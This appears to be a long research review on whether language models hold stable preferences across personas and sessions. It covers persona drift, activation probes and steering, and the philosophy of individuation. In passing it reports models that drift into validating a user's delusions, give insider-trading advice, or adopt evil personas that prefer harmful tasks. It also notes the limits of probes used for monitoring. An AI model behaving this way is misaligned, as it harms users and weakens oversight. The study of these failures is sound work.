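None of these prompts included an instruction to be someone else. An employee may request shorter hours when the staff welfare office asks but not mention it to her manager, and she is the same person both times. She may be more candid with the welfare office, or she may be telling it what it seems to want to hear, and we can't tell from the percentages which is true of the model.

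The percentages varied with the framing, but the order of the models did not. In every framing, Mythos Preview chose the changes more often than Opus 4.6, which chose them more often than Sonnet 4.6. The preference may not carry over from one model to the next, however. According to the commentary *fable and mythos model welfare*, the later Claude Mythos 5 was more willing than other recent models to put helping the user above its own circumstances.

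Anthropic also had Mythos Preview choose between tasks to carry out, drawn from a set of 3,600. The rankings correlated with the original at 0.73 to 0.89 when the researchers phrased the question more casually, told the model that other agents would do the leftover tasks, or asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging. The correlation was only 0.48 when they asked which task was most helpful, so the original ranking reflects more than a judgement of what would be most useful to others.

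### A stable core or a family of stances

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a different set of preferences for each context, and that no single ranking is the model's own. They note that the shifts follow a pattern. For example, all five models moved towards the Global South in the vlog. They suggest that each context may draw on different values picked up in pre-training. If so, a model's choices in a Reddit post and in a news article would be like those of two different people.

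The same numbers are also consistent with a stable core of preferences that varies slightly with the task. A rank correlation of 0.96 is close to what Mazeika and colleagues found between a model's utilities when it played Sanders and when it played Ocasio-Cortez, and far above what they found between Sanders and Trump. The comparison is rough because the lists of outcomes differed, but it suggests that changing the writing task affects a model's preferences much less than assigning it an opposed role. However, a high correlation doesn't establish that there is a single decision-maker, since the model's utilities were also highly correlated when it played two different people with similar politics.

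*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) argues firmly that models have a stable core. The researchers put 150,000 survey-style queries, spread over 625 scenarios, to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They found that each model's answers varied from query to query around a stable centre, and that the centres of advanced models were close together.

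The centre of a model's answers is weak evidence of a single decision-maker on its own, because even answers from two personas taking turns have a centre. The spread is more informative. For 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those within any national group in the survey, which makes strongly opposed personas unlikely. The other ten varied at least as much as the most uniform national group. Zhang and colleagues also used survey answers, and a model with steady opinions in a survey may still make different trade-offs when it has to choose.

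I would put more weight on what kind of choice is at stake than on either label.

A ranking pooled across the five contexts may describe none of them when a model's preferences for two outcomes are close, because the context can then decide which one it prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, ranked saving a life close to protecting an AI's values. Pooling does little harm for outcomes as far apart as a debt and a nuclear war, since the choice is the same in all five contexts.

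Even there, the same decision-maker could give different answers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. The vlog task shows this problem clearly, because the model writes a first-person script for the user to read aloud. Like a ghostwriter, it could praise Brazil for one user and Switzerland for another without any change in its own preferences.

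The researchers reply that their findings about context hold whatever the cause. The findings are enough for a developer who needs to know what a model will write in a school essay, but they don't show how many decision-makers there are. One assistant that adapts to its readers could produce exactly the same five rankings as several personas that each write for their own readers.

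## Persona changes within a session

In the experiments with roles and task contexts, the researchers set the role or context before the first question. The persona can also change after the batch of questions has begun, because a new instruction arrives or the user starts a role-play. It may also change without a request, because the topic suits a different character or the transcript reads less and less like the Assistant's work.

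### How far a conversation moves the model

To follow such changes as they happen, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, examined a model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultants and tutors to ghosts and hives, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. Another language model checked which answers were really in character, and the researchers averaged the activations behind those answers to get a typical state for each role. They did the same for answers the model gave as the default Assistant. The *Assistant Axis* is the difference between two averages:

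v = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average activations across the fully played roles)

A reply's position on the axis is ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's average activations. The brackets mean that matching entries of h and v are multiplied and the products added up. The higher the position, the closer the model's internal state is to the one it has when it answers as the Assistant.

When the researchers left out the Assistant's own answers and searched for the direction along which the roles differ most, they found one similar to the axis in all three models. This suggests that the axis is meaningful, and not just the difference that any two averages would show. Pushing the activations along the axis also changed what the models did. For example, when Qwen was given the role of an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When the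 researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo.

Without the push, Qwen identified as the Assistant despite its assigned role. This may help explain why occupational roles had so little effect on consistency in the tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues, although those tests used other models.

Lu and colleagues had a second model play the user and gave it a backstory and a topic. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual Assistant range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved far outside it. All three models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user.

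In one case study, a simulated user told Qwen that something more than pattern matching was going on inside it. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user kept pushing and mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen's position on the axis fell and it began to encourage the user's theories.

Technical questions, editing requests and practical how-to questions kept the models near the Assistant end of the axis. Demands that the model reflect on its own nature, emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. Their data can't fully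 separate these two influences, because nearly every message in a therapy-like conversation is about emotions.

A model can also return to the Assistant persona. In another case study, a user's first message told Qwen to be a broker of inside information for illegal trading. Its position dropped out of the Assistant range, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it was back in that range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repetitions. A batch spanning the whole conversation would have contained answers from both states.

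The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant persona, but it doesn't identify which persona has replaced it. The angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, yet the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon. Two sessions can therefore have the same position on the axis even though different personas are making the choices.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to prevent drift, which they call *activation capping*. Whenever the position falls below a set minimum, the software raises it to that minimum. The best settings reduced harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues did not test whether capping also keeps a model's choices steady.

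### Long coding sessions

Coding hardly changed the models in these conversations, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *CONTEXTECHO* that models do change during real coding work. They collected 57 sessions in which volunteers had used the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI on their own projects. In these sessions a model reads files, runs commands and edits programs, often over hundreds or thousands of steps.

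The researchers measured persona without disturbing the session. They copied the transcript up to some point, added one question to the copy, recorded the reply and discarded the copy. The main questions included "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored each reply from 0 to 3. A reply that disclaims personal preferences scores 3, and one that simply commits to Python scores 0. The researchers also asked each question after meaningless filler text of the same length, and computed:

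gap = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

A positive gap means that the model sounds less like the cautious default assistant after real work than after filler.

Of 23 models given the same 9,643-step session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all twelve points, the average gap ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. Anthropic's four models covered most of that range, from −0.05 to +0.83.

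Ding and colleagues call this persona drift, but most of the change came early. They tested the four Anthropic models more densely near the start of the session:

| Model | Gap at step 1 | Step 5 | Step 25 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.68 | +0.44 | +0.64 | +0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.68 | +1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.24 | +0.64 | +0.80 | +1.08 |
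| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.12 |

Opus 4.1 spoke freely about its preferences in both conditions, averaging 0.93 across the full session after real work and 0.88 after filler. Its small gaps therefore don't mean that it kept to the Assistant's cautious manner.

When a transcript gets too long, coding tools replace the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Across 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the average gap changed by only −0.03, too little to count as a return to the default persona.

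The size of the effect depends heavily on which judge scores the sessions. In the full set of sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 had an average gap of +0.165 from the main judge, but the averages from five different judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166. The order of the models varied less, and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 had higher average gaps than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 with every judge. In a later round in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap of all, at +1.20, while GPT-6 Astra had almost none.

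These sessions were far longer than those of Lu and colleagues, but that probably isn't the main reason the findings on coding disagree. Sonnet 4.5 had already shifted at the first step, and most of the tests seem to have shown the models only a window of about 30,000 characters. Tests with uncut transcripts gave much the same pattern.

A better explanation is that the two studies measure different things. Lu and colleagues read a model's internal state, and Ding and colleagues scored how its replies sounded. To test whether the two measures move together, Ding and colleagues took Qwen 3 32B, one of the models in the earlier study, and pushed its activations back towards the Assistant end of the axis after a coding session. Its position on the axis recovered, but the score for its replies fell by 0.24. They tried only one layer of the network and four strengths, so another setting might have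 worked. Still, a model can apparently be near the Assistant on one measure and away from it on the other.

All 23 models received the same session from a Claude model, so models from other companies were continuing a conversation in Claude's voice. They may have picked up Claude's manner rather than drifted from their own. Shuffled pieces of real sessions and transcripts of unrelated sessions shifted the replies about as much as the original session did, so the effect looks less like a slow change in one character and more like the effect of task context in the experiments by Trhlik and colleagues.

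It's also doubtful that a new decision-maker has appeared. When asked who they were, the models gave much the same answers as before, even when they had begun giving opinions more freely. The scoring records whether a model names a favourite programming language, not whether its favourite has changed. If the cautious assistant were forced to choose a language, it might also pick Python.

The researchers restored the cautious manner with a short exchange of about 78 tokens, but this exchange wouldn't be suitable for preparing a model for a preference test because it tells the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences. Repeating the same instruction before and after the transcript worked just as well, and unrelated exchanges of the same shape recovered part of the score.

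### Arguing both sides

A persona can also alternate from one turn to the next. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, observed this in an internal marker of factuality. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, each followed by the true or the false answer, and found a direction in its activations that separates the two. They included examples in which the user had declared "opposite day" and wanted every answer reversed, so that the direction would not simply track the answer the model was supposed to give.

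Write φ(q, a) for how factual answer a to question q appears along this direction. The researchers summarised a set of questions by its margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

A positive margin means that the activations mark the true answers as more factual. A negative margin means the reverse.

They then replayed prepared conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's side. In one, the model talks about its own consciousness. In another, it praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin turned negative for questions about each conversation's topic but stayed positive for general science. Gemma's accuracy followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, it fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general science.

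The clearest evidence for a change of role comes from a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The marker flipped back and forth as Gemma played each side in turn. Another model had written the script, so the flips did not result from Gemma's own writing. The earlier conversation about consciousness gave similar results whether it was replayed or Gemma wrote its own replies. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect, even one about a conscious language model named Gemma. Lampinen and colleagues interpret the flips as role-play rather than changes in what the model believes.

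The flips also suggest that unrelated control questions could miss a change of persona. A researcher might add some general questions to a batch, find the answers unchanged and conclude that the decision-maker hadn't changed either. Gemma would have passed such a check after the chakra conversation because its two states, like Alice and Bob, differed mainly on the topic that triggered them.

The experiment covers only a few conversations, and the marker tracks factuality rather than preference. A change in what a model treats as true can still change its choices. If Gemma now treats chakra healing as effective, it might choose a healer over a doctor even though its preference for the patient's recovery has not changed.

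### What a shift does to a batch

None of these three studies had a model make the same set of choices before and after a shift. They measured internal states, manner of speaking and answers to factual questions. Gilg and colleagues showed that an instruction to be evil can rearrange a model's preferences, but a conversation about a user's troubles may change them much less. A shift's effect on a consistency test depends on when the shift happens and how the researcher ordered the questions.

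Suppose that in one session a model answers 20 questions about money and then 20 about its own deletion, and its persona changes between the two sets. Its answers are cautious about money and reckless about deletion. They could come from one chooser with both attitudes or from two choosers with one each. Shuffling the questions would spread each topic across the session, but it wouldn't separate a change of persona from other effects of a long transcript, because the second persona would still answer the later questions.

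How much a budget test can detect also depends on when the persona changes. If it changes after k of 25 purchases, then k × (25 − k) of the 300 pairs of purchases include one from each persona. A change after the twelfth purchase gives 156 such pairs, and a change after the second gives only 46. These pairs may still not conflict, as in the two-budget example when the coffee drinker shops first.

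Repeating questions can also mislead. Suppose a researcher asks about each pair of options ten times in one session, and the two personas disagree about every pair. If she spreads the repetitions evenly over the session, the model picks each option five times and looks indifferent. If she asks about each pair ten times in a row, the model looks decisive about almost every pair, and only comparing its choices across pairs can reveal a conflict.

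The order of questions can change a model's answers even when the instructions stay the same. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues asked models to rate 71 statements from two personality questionnaires on a scale of 1 to 5. The models answered one statement at a time and could see their earlier answers. Each model answered the statements in 250 random orders at a temperature of zero, so nearly all the variation between runs came from the order. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. An answer that moved by one point in a tenth of the orders would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

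Some personas were also more consistent than others. The models' answers varied more than the default Assistant's when they were given instructions based on the symptoms of schizophrenia, and less when they played a Buddhist monk. If consistency drops after a change of persona, the reason may be that the new persona is less consistent, rather than that the model is mixing two rankings.

Letting a model see its earlier answers creates a further problem, because it can choose new answers to match them. Suppose a model has no ranking of the options and picks between two at random unless its earlier answers imply a result, in which case it follows them. If it has picked soup over a sandwich and a sandwich over salad, it will pick soup over salad. Its choices will never form a cycle within a session, but in another session it may show the opposite ranking just as consistently. Shanahan and colleagues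 describe a game of twenty questions that works the same way.

If a model invented a new ranking in each session, comparing many sessions would reveal it, because each option in a pair would win half the time. Chen and colleagues compared runs of GPT-3.5 and found them very similar, so that model wasn't inventing a new ranking each time, though it may have used the transcript to keep its choices consistent when two options were close.

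Tosato and colleagues reworded the statements in 100 ways and compared runs in which models could see their earlier answers with runs in which they couldn't. Seeing the earlier answers made the runs differ more in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights, and less in four larger ones. These figures compare answers across runs, so they don't directly measure whether a model's answers are consistent within one run. The result for the smaller models is what we would expect if a model commits to an early answer and builds on it, since a slight difference in wording could then lead two runs to different answers. In the larger models, something in the transcript seems to have made the answers more similar across runs. Four models are too few to be confident that size explains the difference.

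Other studies found that larger models changed more. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots discuss 36 personal themes, such as their values and feelings, and found more drift in larger models. Assigning a persona did not reliably prevent this drift. Lampinen and colleagues also saw weaker flips in a 12-billion-weight Gemma than in the 27-billion one, and hardly any in the smallest model they tried. Larger models may follow the transcript more closely, which would make these results consistent with those of Tosato and colleagues. A questionnaire full of similar answers would then keep larger models steady, while an intimate conversation would change them. This is a guess, since the studies used different models and measures.

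Asking each question in a fresh call removes the effects of question order and visible answers, but it measures only whether the same prompt brings out choosers with the same preferences each time, not whether one chooser continues through a session. That may be enough for a company whose customers send single questions, but a company whose model works on a project all day also needs to know how the model chooses after dozens of earlier decisions.

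With the copying method of Ding and colleagues, a researcher could copy a session at one point, once for each question, and discard the copies afterwards. All the answers would then share the same past, and none could draw on another. The researcher could also put the same questions to copies made before the persona changed.

Asking a question can affect the persona, even on a copy. Before each question, Ding and colleagues told the model to set the coding task aside for a moment, and this instruction alone changed Sonnet 4.5's average score by 0.26. If Lu and colleagues are right that the latest message matters most, a short request to pick A or B could move the model back towards the Assistant persona.

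## What happens inside the model when the persona changes

Choices alone can't show whether two personas share a mechanism. When an evil persona picks the tasks that the Assistant avoids, the network may be using a separate mechanism for each persona, or one mechanism that works differently in each. Gilg and colleagues looked for evidence inside two open models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

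### Reading preferences from activations

The researchers gave each model pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and let it choose which one to carry out. The pool included real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics problems and requests for help with harmful acts. The researchers fitted a utility for each task from these choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then showed the model each task on its own and recorded its activations around the end of the user's message.

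A *linear probe* is a formula that turns these activations into one score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the activations, of which Gemma has 5,376 at each layer, and the w's are coefficients. The researchers chose the coefficients to bring the scores as close as possible to the utilities, then checked the scores on 1,000 held-out tasks. On those tasks, the correlation between scores and utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. The coefficients also define a direction in the model's activations, called the *preference vector*. The further a task's activations lie along it, the more the model should like the task.

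A probe can predict a model's preferences by detecting what a task is about rather than how much the model likes it. If Gemma likes mathematics, for example, a probe that only detects mathematics will give many of its favourite tasks high scores. To test how well a task's content alone predicts preferences, the researchers fitted the same kind of probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts a text into numbers reflecting its meaning. The probes on Gemma and Qwen predicted the utilities better than this one did, and the difference was larger for topics missing from the training data.

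An earlier report from the same project, *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, used an encoder with only 22 million weights. A reader objected that this was too weak a comparison, and a much larger encoder predicted preferences almost as well as a probe on Gemma's base version. The paper uses the larger encoder, and the probes on the two chat models still predict preferences better.

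A stronger test keeps the task fixed and changes the persona. In one such test, the model read two versions of a ten-sentence biography that differed in only one sentence, such as whether the character found TED talks on AI fascinating or painfully dull. When the probe's scores under the two versions were compared, the task that matched the edited sentence ranked first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. A probe that responded only to the task could not have produced this result.

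The probe's scores followed the model's choices under both "You hate cheese" and "You adore cheese". Mentioning cheese might draw the model's attention to it, but that alone wouldn't explain this result. The scores followed the model's choices even when the task was a maths problem about cheese, where a liking for maths competed with a dislike of cheese.

### The Assistant's probe on an evil persona

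Gilg and colleagues then applied the idea to whole characters. They wrote instructions for six personas with very different preferences: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They fitted separate utilities for each persona on Gemma, then scored Gemma's activations with the probe they had trained on the Assistant.

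Kross is the evil persona whose utilities correlate with the Assistant's at −0.146. The Assistant's probe predicted his utilities at +0.243.

The −0.146 is the right comparison because a probe that reads only the task would give it the same score under every persona, so its scores would keep following the Assistant's utilities. Even if they matched those utilities perfectly, they would correlate with Kross's at −0.146, and random errors would only bring the correlation closer to zero. A clearly positive correlation therefore requires scores that change with the persona, in the direction of Kross's preferences. The same comparison also helps avoid overrating a probe when a persona resembles the Assistant, since the probe could predict that persona's choices well without detecting any change.

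The prediction is still weak. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in Kross's utilities, compared with about 75% for the same probe on the Assistant's. If the scores and utilities are roughly bell-shaped, the probe would put two random tasks in Kross's order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In *models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a similar probe had a correlation of −0.16 with a prompted sadist's utilities, so the positive correlation for Kross may depend on details of the probe or the persona's instructions.

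A clearer reversal appeared when the researchers compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites of them, about 500 of each. This time they read the activations at the end of the model's turn, whose text they had supplied themselves. In Gemma, the standardised gap between harmful and harmless items went from −4.52 under the Assistant to +1.15 under the evil persona, so the probe gave the harmful ones higher scores. The text encoder did not reproduce this flip. The flip resembles what Lampinen and colleagues saw in Gemma's factuality marker. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

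Some information also transfers to personas other than the evil one. The researchers trained a probe on each of the seven characters, including the Assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe's predictions correlated more strongly with the tested character's utilities than the training character's utilities did. The probe's correlation averaged about 0.44.

However, the probes' scores also reflected the preferences of the character they were trained on. Among the 30 combinations without the Assistant, a probe's scores correlated at 0.674 with those preferences and at only 0.43 with the preferences of the character who was answering. A developer who used a probe trained on the Assistant to monitor another persona could mistake the Assistant's preferences for that persona's.

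Some probes may have learned shortcuts. The slacker's probe predicted its own persona most accurately but transferred worst to the others, perhaps because a slacker's preferences depend on how much work a task appears to involve, which matters less to the other personas. Training a probe on four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised its average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. This suggests a probe trained on one persona misses part of what the personas share, but a wider mix is also more likely to include a persona similar to the new one.

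### Steering the choice

A probe can show that activations contain information about preferences, but not that the model uses it. *Steering* tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. As Gemma read two tasks, the researchers pushed one task's activations up along the preference vector and the other's down:

- favoured task: h → h + c·s·v
- other task: h → h − c·s·v

Here v is the preference vector scaled to length 1, s is the typical size of the activations, and c, which goes up to 0.06, sets the strength of the push.

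In the later experiments, researchers used a vector from the Assistant's probe to steer the model's choices in 150 pairs of tasks. Reversing the vector's direction changed the probability of choosing a given task by about 90 percentage points on average across the six personas, roughly from 5% to 95%. In the earlier report, the effect was only about 17 percentage points, and a random direction had almost no effect. The later experiments intervened at an earlier layer, where steering was most effective.

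The vector doesn't seem to stand for a fixed value such as cruelty, or just to make the model follow its persona's instructions more closely. When the researchers used it to push in favour of a harmless task, the evil persona chose that task over a harmful one, against its instructions. The effect on open questions depended on the persona. When the personas answered questions about themselves, a positive push raised the evil persona's evilness, as rated by another model, from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale.

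In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, Williams (2026) considers this the strongest evidence so far that a common scale of value drives a model's choices. But Williams also notes that the vector can be at most part of the mechanism, because about 98–99% of Gemma's choices stayed the same when Gilg and colleagues removed it from the model's activations. Since Gemma can evidently choose without the vector, a strong push may exaggerate how much it normally contributes. Gilg and colleagues also chose the maximum strength after seeing the results, and pushing on only one of the two tasks had about half the effect.

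In another experiment, researchers traced where Gemma stores its choice. They presented two tasks in reverse order, copied the activations from the end of that message, and pasted them into a run with the original order. In a sample of 200 prompts, this flipped the choice about 84% of the time. When the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, the choice still flipped about 31% of the time. Gemma therefore appears to store both a position in the list and the preferred task. The experiment didn't compare personas, so Gemma may store choices differently under other personas.

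### Where transfer and steering fail

Steering did not work on Qwen, even though the probe predicted its preferences more accurately than Gemma's. Across six layers, the largest change in the probability of choosing a task was 0.06, and much stronger steering did not clearly help. The test used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and steering a single direction is often less effective in such models. Qwen may still use the information the probe detects, but the experiment gives no evidence that it does.

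Transfer failed in a different experiment on Qwen, in which Gilg and colleagues used additional training to give the model a sadist persona and compared it with the default Assistant. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at +0.05. Each probe worked much better on its own persona, at 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

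A failed probe doesn't establish that the sadist has its own mechanism. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) explains that a probe can fail on new data because it has learned correlations peculiar to its training data, even if the model still represents the relevant behaviour. The slacker's probe may have failed for this reason.

Training can also change the direction in which a model stores information. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied probes that separate true from false statements, on a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures raised scores by only 0.05 for falsehoods those figures believed. *Emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model broadly malicious, raised scores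 by 0.28 for falsehoods about historical evils and substantially rotated the direction that marked truth.

This may matter for the sadist, because half of its training examples came from models with emergent misalignment. But a rotation probably doesn't fully explain the failed transfer, because probes from the original model still detected the change in the truth experiments.

A probe trained on the default model can still work on a persona that has been trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues tested eleven such characters in Llama-3.1-8B, and for all of them the probe predicted the character's utilities better than the default model's utilities did. For a character that hid malice in apparently helpful advice, the default model's utilities correlated with the character's at −0.14, while the probe's predictions correlated at 0.25. The researchers picked the best layer for each character,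 which makes the probe look somewhat better. They suggest that smaller models may represent different personas' preferences in a shared space, while larger ones keep them more separate. This remains a guess, because it rests on three models that also differ in design and training.

### One mechanism, several sets of values

If the network had one set of values and the persona only changed how the model expressed them, the probe's scores should have stayed close to the Assistant's preferences under every persona. The biography test and the reversal on harmful requests are evidence against this view. Beckmann and Butlin, who also co-authored the probe study, conclude that the probe tracks the current persona's preferences rather than any the model has regardless of persona.

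Gilg and colleagues also checked whether the Assistant's preferences underlay those of the other characters. After they accounted for which character the probe came from and which character was answering, the remaining pattern in the scores resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's. It also came close to Aura's and the strategist's. The researchers found no set of preferences independent of persona, although a single probe could miss one.

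Some dispositions may still persist across characters. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play characters in 40 stories and compared their decisions with those the same models made without a persona. In about three-quarters of decisions, the choice made without a persona was one the persona would also accept. Where the two differed, the models were more cautious without a persona. A shared tendency towards caution would fit these results, and it could affect many personas' choices without giving them all the same ranking of options.

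Other studies of model internals also find parts that personas share. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke Gemma-3-4B's activations into components that often match recognisable concepts or behaviours. A component that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for each of four assigned roles. Characters in stories the model wrote mostly lacked such Assistant components. Because the four roles were a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog, the study provides little evidence about personas with opposed values.

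Williams describes a related finding by Anthropic researchers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same representations of emotion for the Assistant, the user and fictional characters. This shows how one mechanism can serve several characters without giving them the same feelings or aims.

The evidence on preferences differs between the three models:

| Model | Personas set by instructions | Personas set by training | Steering |
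|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | The Assistant's probe beats the utility correlation for all six | No result | Strong effect under all six personas |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | The probe follows changes in a biography | Almost no transfer to or from the sadist | No clear effect in a small test |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No result | The default model's probe beats the utility correlation for all eleven | No result |

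For Gemma, the data favour a partly shared mechanism that serves several sets of values. Llama's probe results also suggest one, but without steering experiments they don't show that the model uses the shared information. Qwen's result for the sadist persona is consistent with separate mechanisms, but it could also mean that the probe failed to generalise.

In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the October 2026 version of the paper, they claim only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas they tested.

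Even sharing the whole mechanism wouldn't make the Assistant and Kross one decision-maker. Ann's and Ben's brains probably compare lunches in much the same way, but Ann and Ben still want different lunches.

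## Which entity the preferences would belong to

When Ann ticks her choices on the lunch form, they are clearly hers, but a language model's choices could belong to its weights, to one session or to a persona. Philosophers call the problem of deciding between such candidates the *individuation problem*. Beckmann and Butlin point out that it arises even for someone who treats a model's mental states as a useful fiction. Researchers who test for consistency implicitly take a position on it, because they attribute all the choices in a batch to one decision-maker.

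### Candidates and their batches

Each candidate calls for a different batch:

| Candidate | What it is | Batch to test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, wherever they run | Choices from every kind of prompt, persona and session |
| Physical instance | One piece of hardware running the model for a period | Everything that hardware computed in that period, for all its users |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one session, on whatever hardware | All choices by that model in one session |
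| Thread | A chain of conversation steps, each taking over the history of the one before, even if the model changes | All choices in one session, including those after a change of model |
| Instance-persona | The part of a virtual instance in which one persona is active | Choices in one session between two changes of persona |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms in a running model that produce its behaviour when one persona is active | Choices from all of the model's sessions while that persona is active |
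| Forward pass | One run of the network, which produces one token | One token, so at most one choice |

The same experiment can therefore test one candidate well and another not at all. Mazeika and colleagues sampled each answer independently. If the decision-maker is a virtual instance, each call had a different one, which made only one choice and so could not contradict itself. The coherent utilities would then show how similarly thousands of short-lived instances choose. If the decision-maker is a model-persona, the calls without an assigned role are roughly the right set to test, provided that the Assistant answered all of them. If it is the model, that set is too narrow, because it leaves out the choices made in the role of Joe Biden.

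What counts as contamination also depends on which entity is being tested. A model that can see its earlier answers may copy them, which contaminates a test of the model or a model-persona. For a virtual instance, though, remembering earlier answers is part of being one chooser, just as Ann is allowed to remember her last tick.

### From the model to the conversation

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He starts from the many emails he receives from people who believe a new being has emerged from their long exchanges with a chatbot. He calls this being Aura. The Aura persona in Gilg and colleagues' experiments is a similar character.

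Chalmers uses the term *quasi-desires* to avoid having to settle first whether a chatbot has a mind. A system has a quasi-desire if an observer can interpret its behaviour as wanting something. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), Chalmers admits that such states are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. Fitted utilities are just as easy to have, because they only summarise behaviour, and they leave open whose behaviour it is.

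According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers has three objections to attributing the preferences to the model. It is an abstract object that need not run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. A defender can answer the objection about abstractness by attributing the preferences to the model as it actually runs. The lack of change matters less for preferences than for memories, because a stable ranking is supposed to stay the same. The objection about behaviour is the most serious. The modest shifts between writing tasks wouldn't establish it, but the gap between the Assistant's utilities and the evil persona's is large enough to support it.

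The hardware that runs a model is a poor candidate for the entity that holds the preferences. One processor may handle several users' conversations at the same time, and successive messages in one conversation may go to New York, then Texas, then California. A batch of responses from one machine would therefore mix parts of unrelated conversations, and there is no reason to expect the preferences in them to agree. This is why Chalmers and others moved to virtual instances, which stay with the session wherever the computing happens.

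Virtual instances also have a problem, because some services switch between models during a session. Chalmers therefore prefers threads. A thread is a chain of steps, each of which receives the conversation so far as its context.

Suppose a service sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. In one conversation, the fast model picks soup over a sandwich and a sandwich over salad, and the reasoning model then picks salad over soup. If the decision-maker is the thread, it made all three choices and contradicted itself. But if each virtual instance is a separate decision-maker, one made the first two choices and another made the third, so neither contradicted itself.

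Congdon objects that two different models could even take turns at every token, and he expects the resulting text would still be coherent, though he hasn't tried it. If he is right, the choices in that text might also be consistent, since each model could read what had already been chosen. A thread could therefore look like a single decision-maker even if the models that wrote it share no ranking of the options.

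### What carries over between tokens

The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate that lasts through a conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin report his argument, memories, beliefs and character connect a person's earlier and later selves, whereas only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one forward pass to the next. Birch considers this far too little, and calls the character in the conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". If he is right, the choices in a batch of forty don't belong to any one entity. A utility function fitted to them might still predict the forty-first choice, but it wouldn't describe any entity's preferences.

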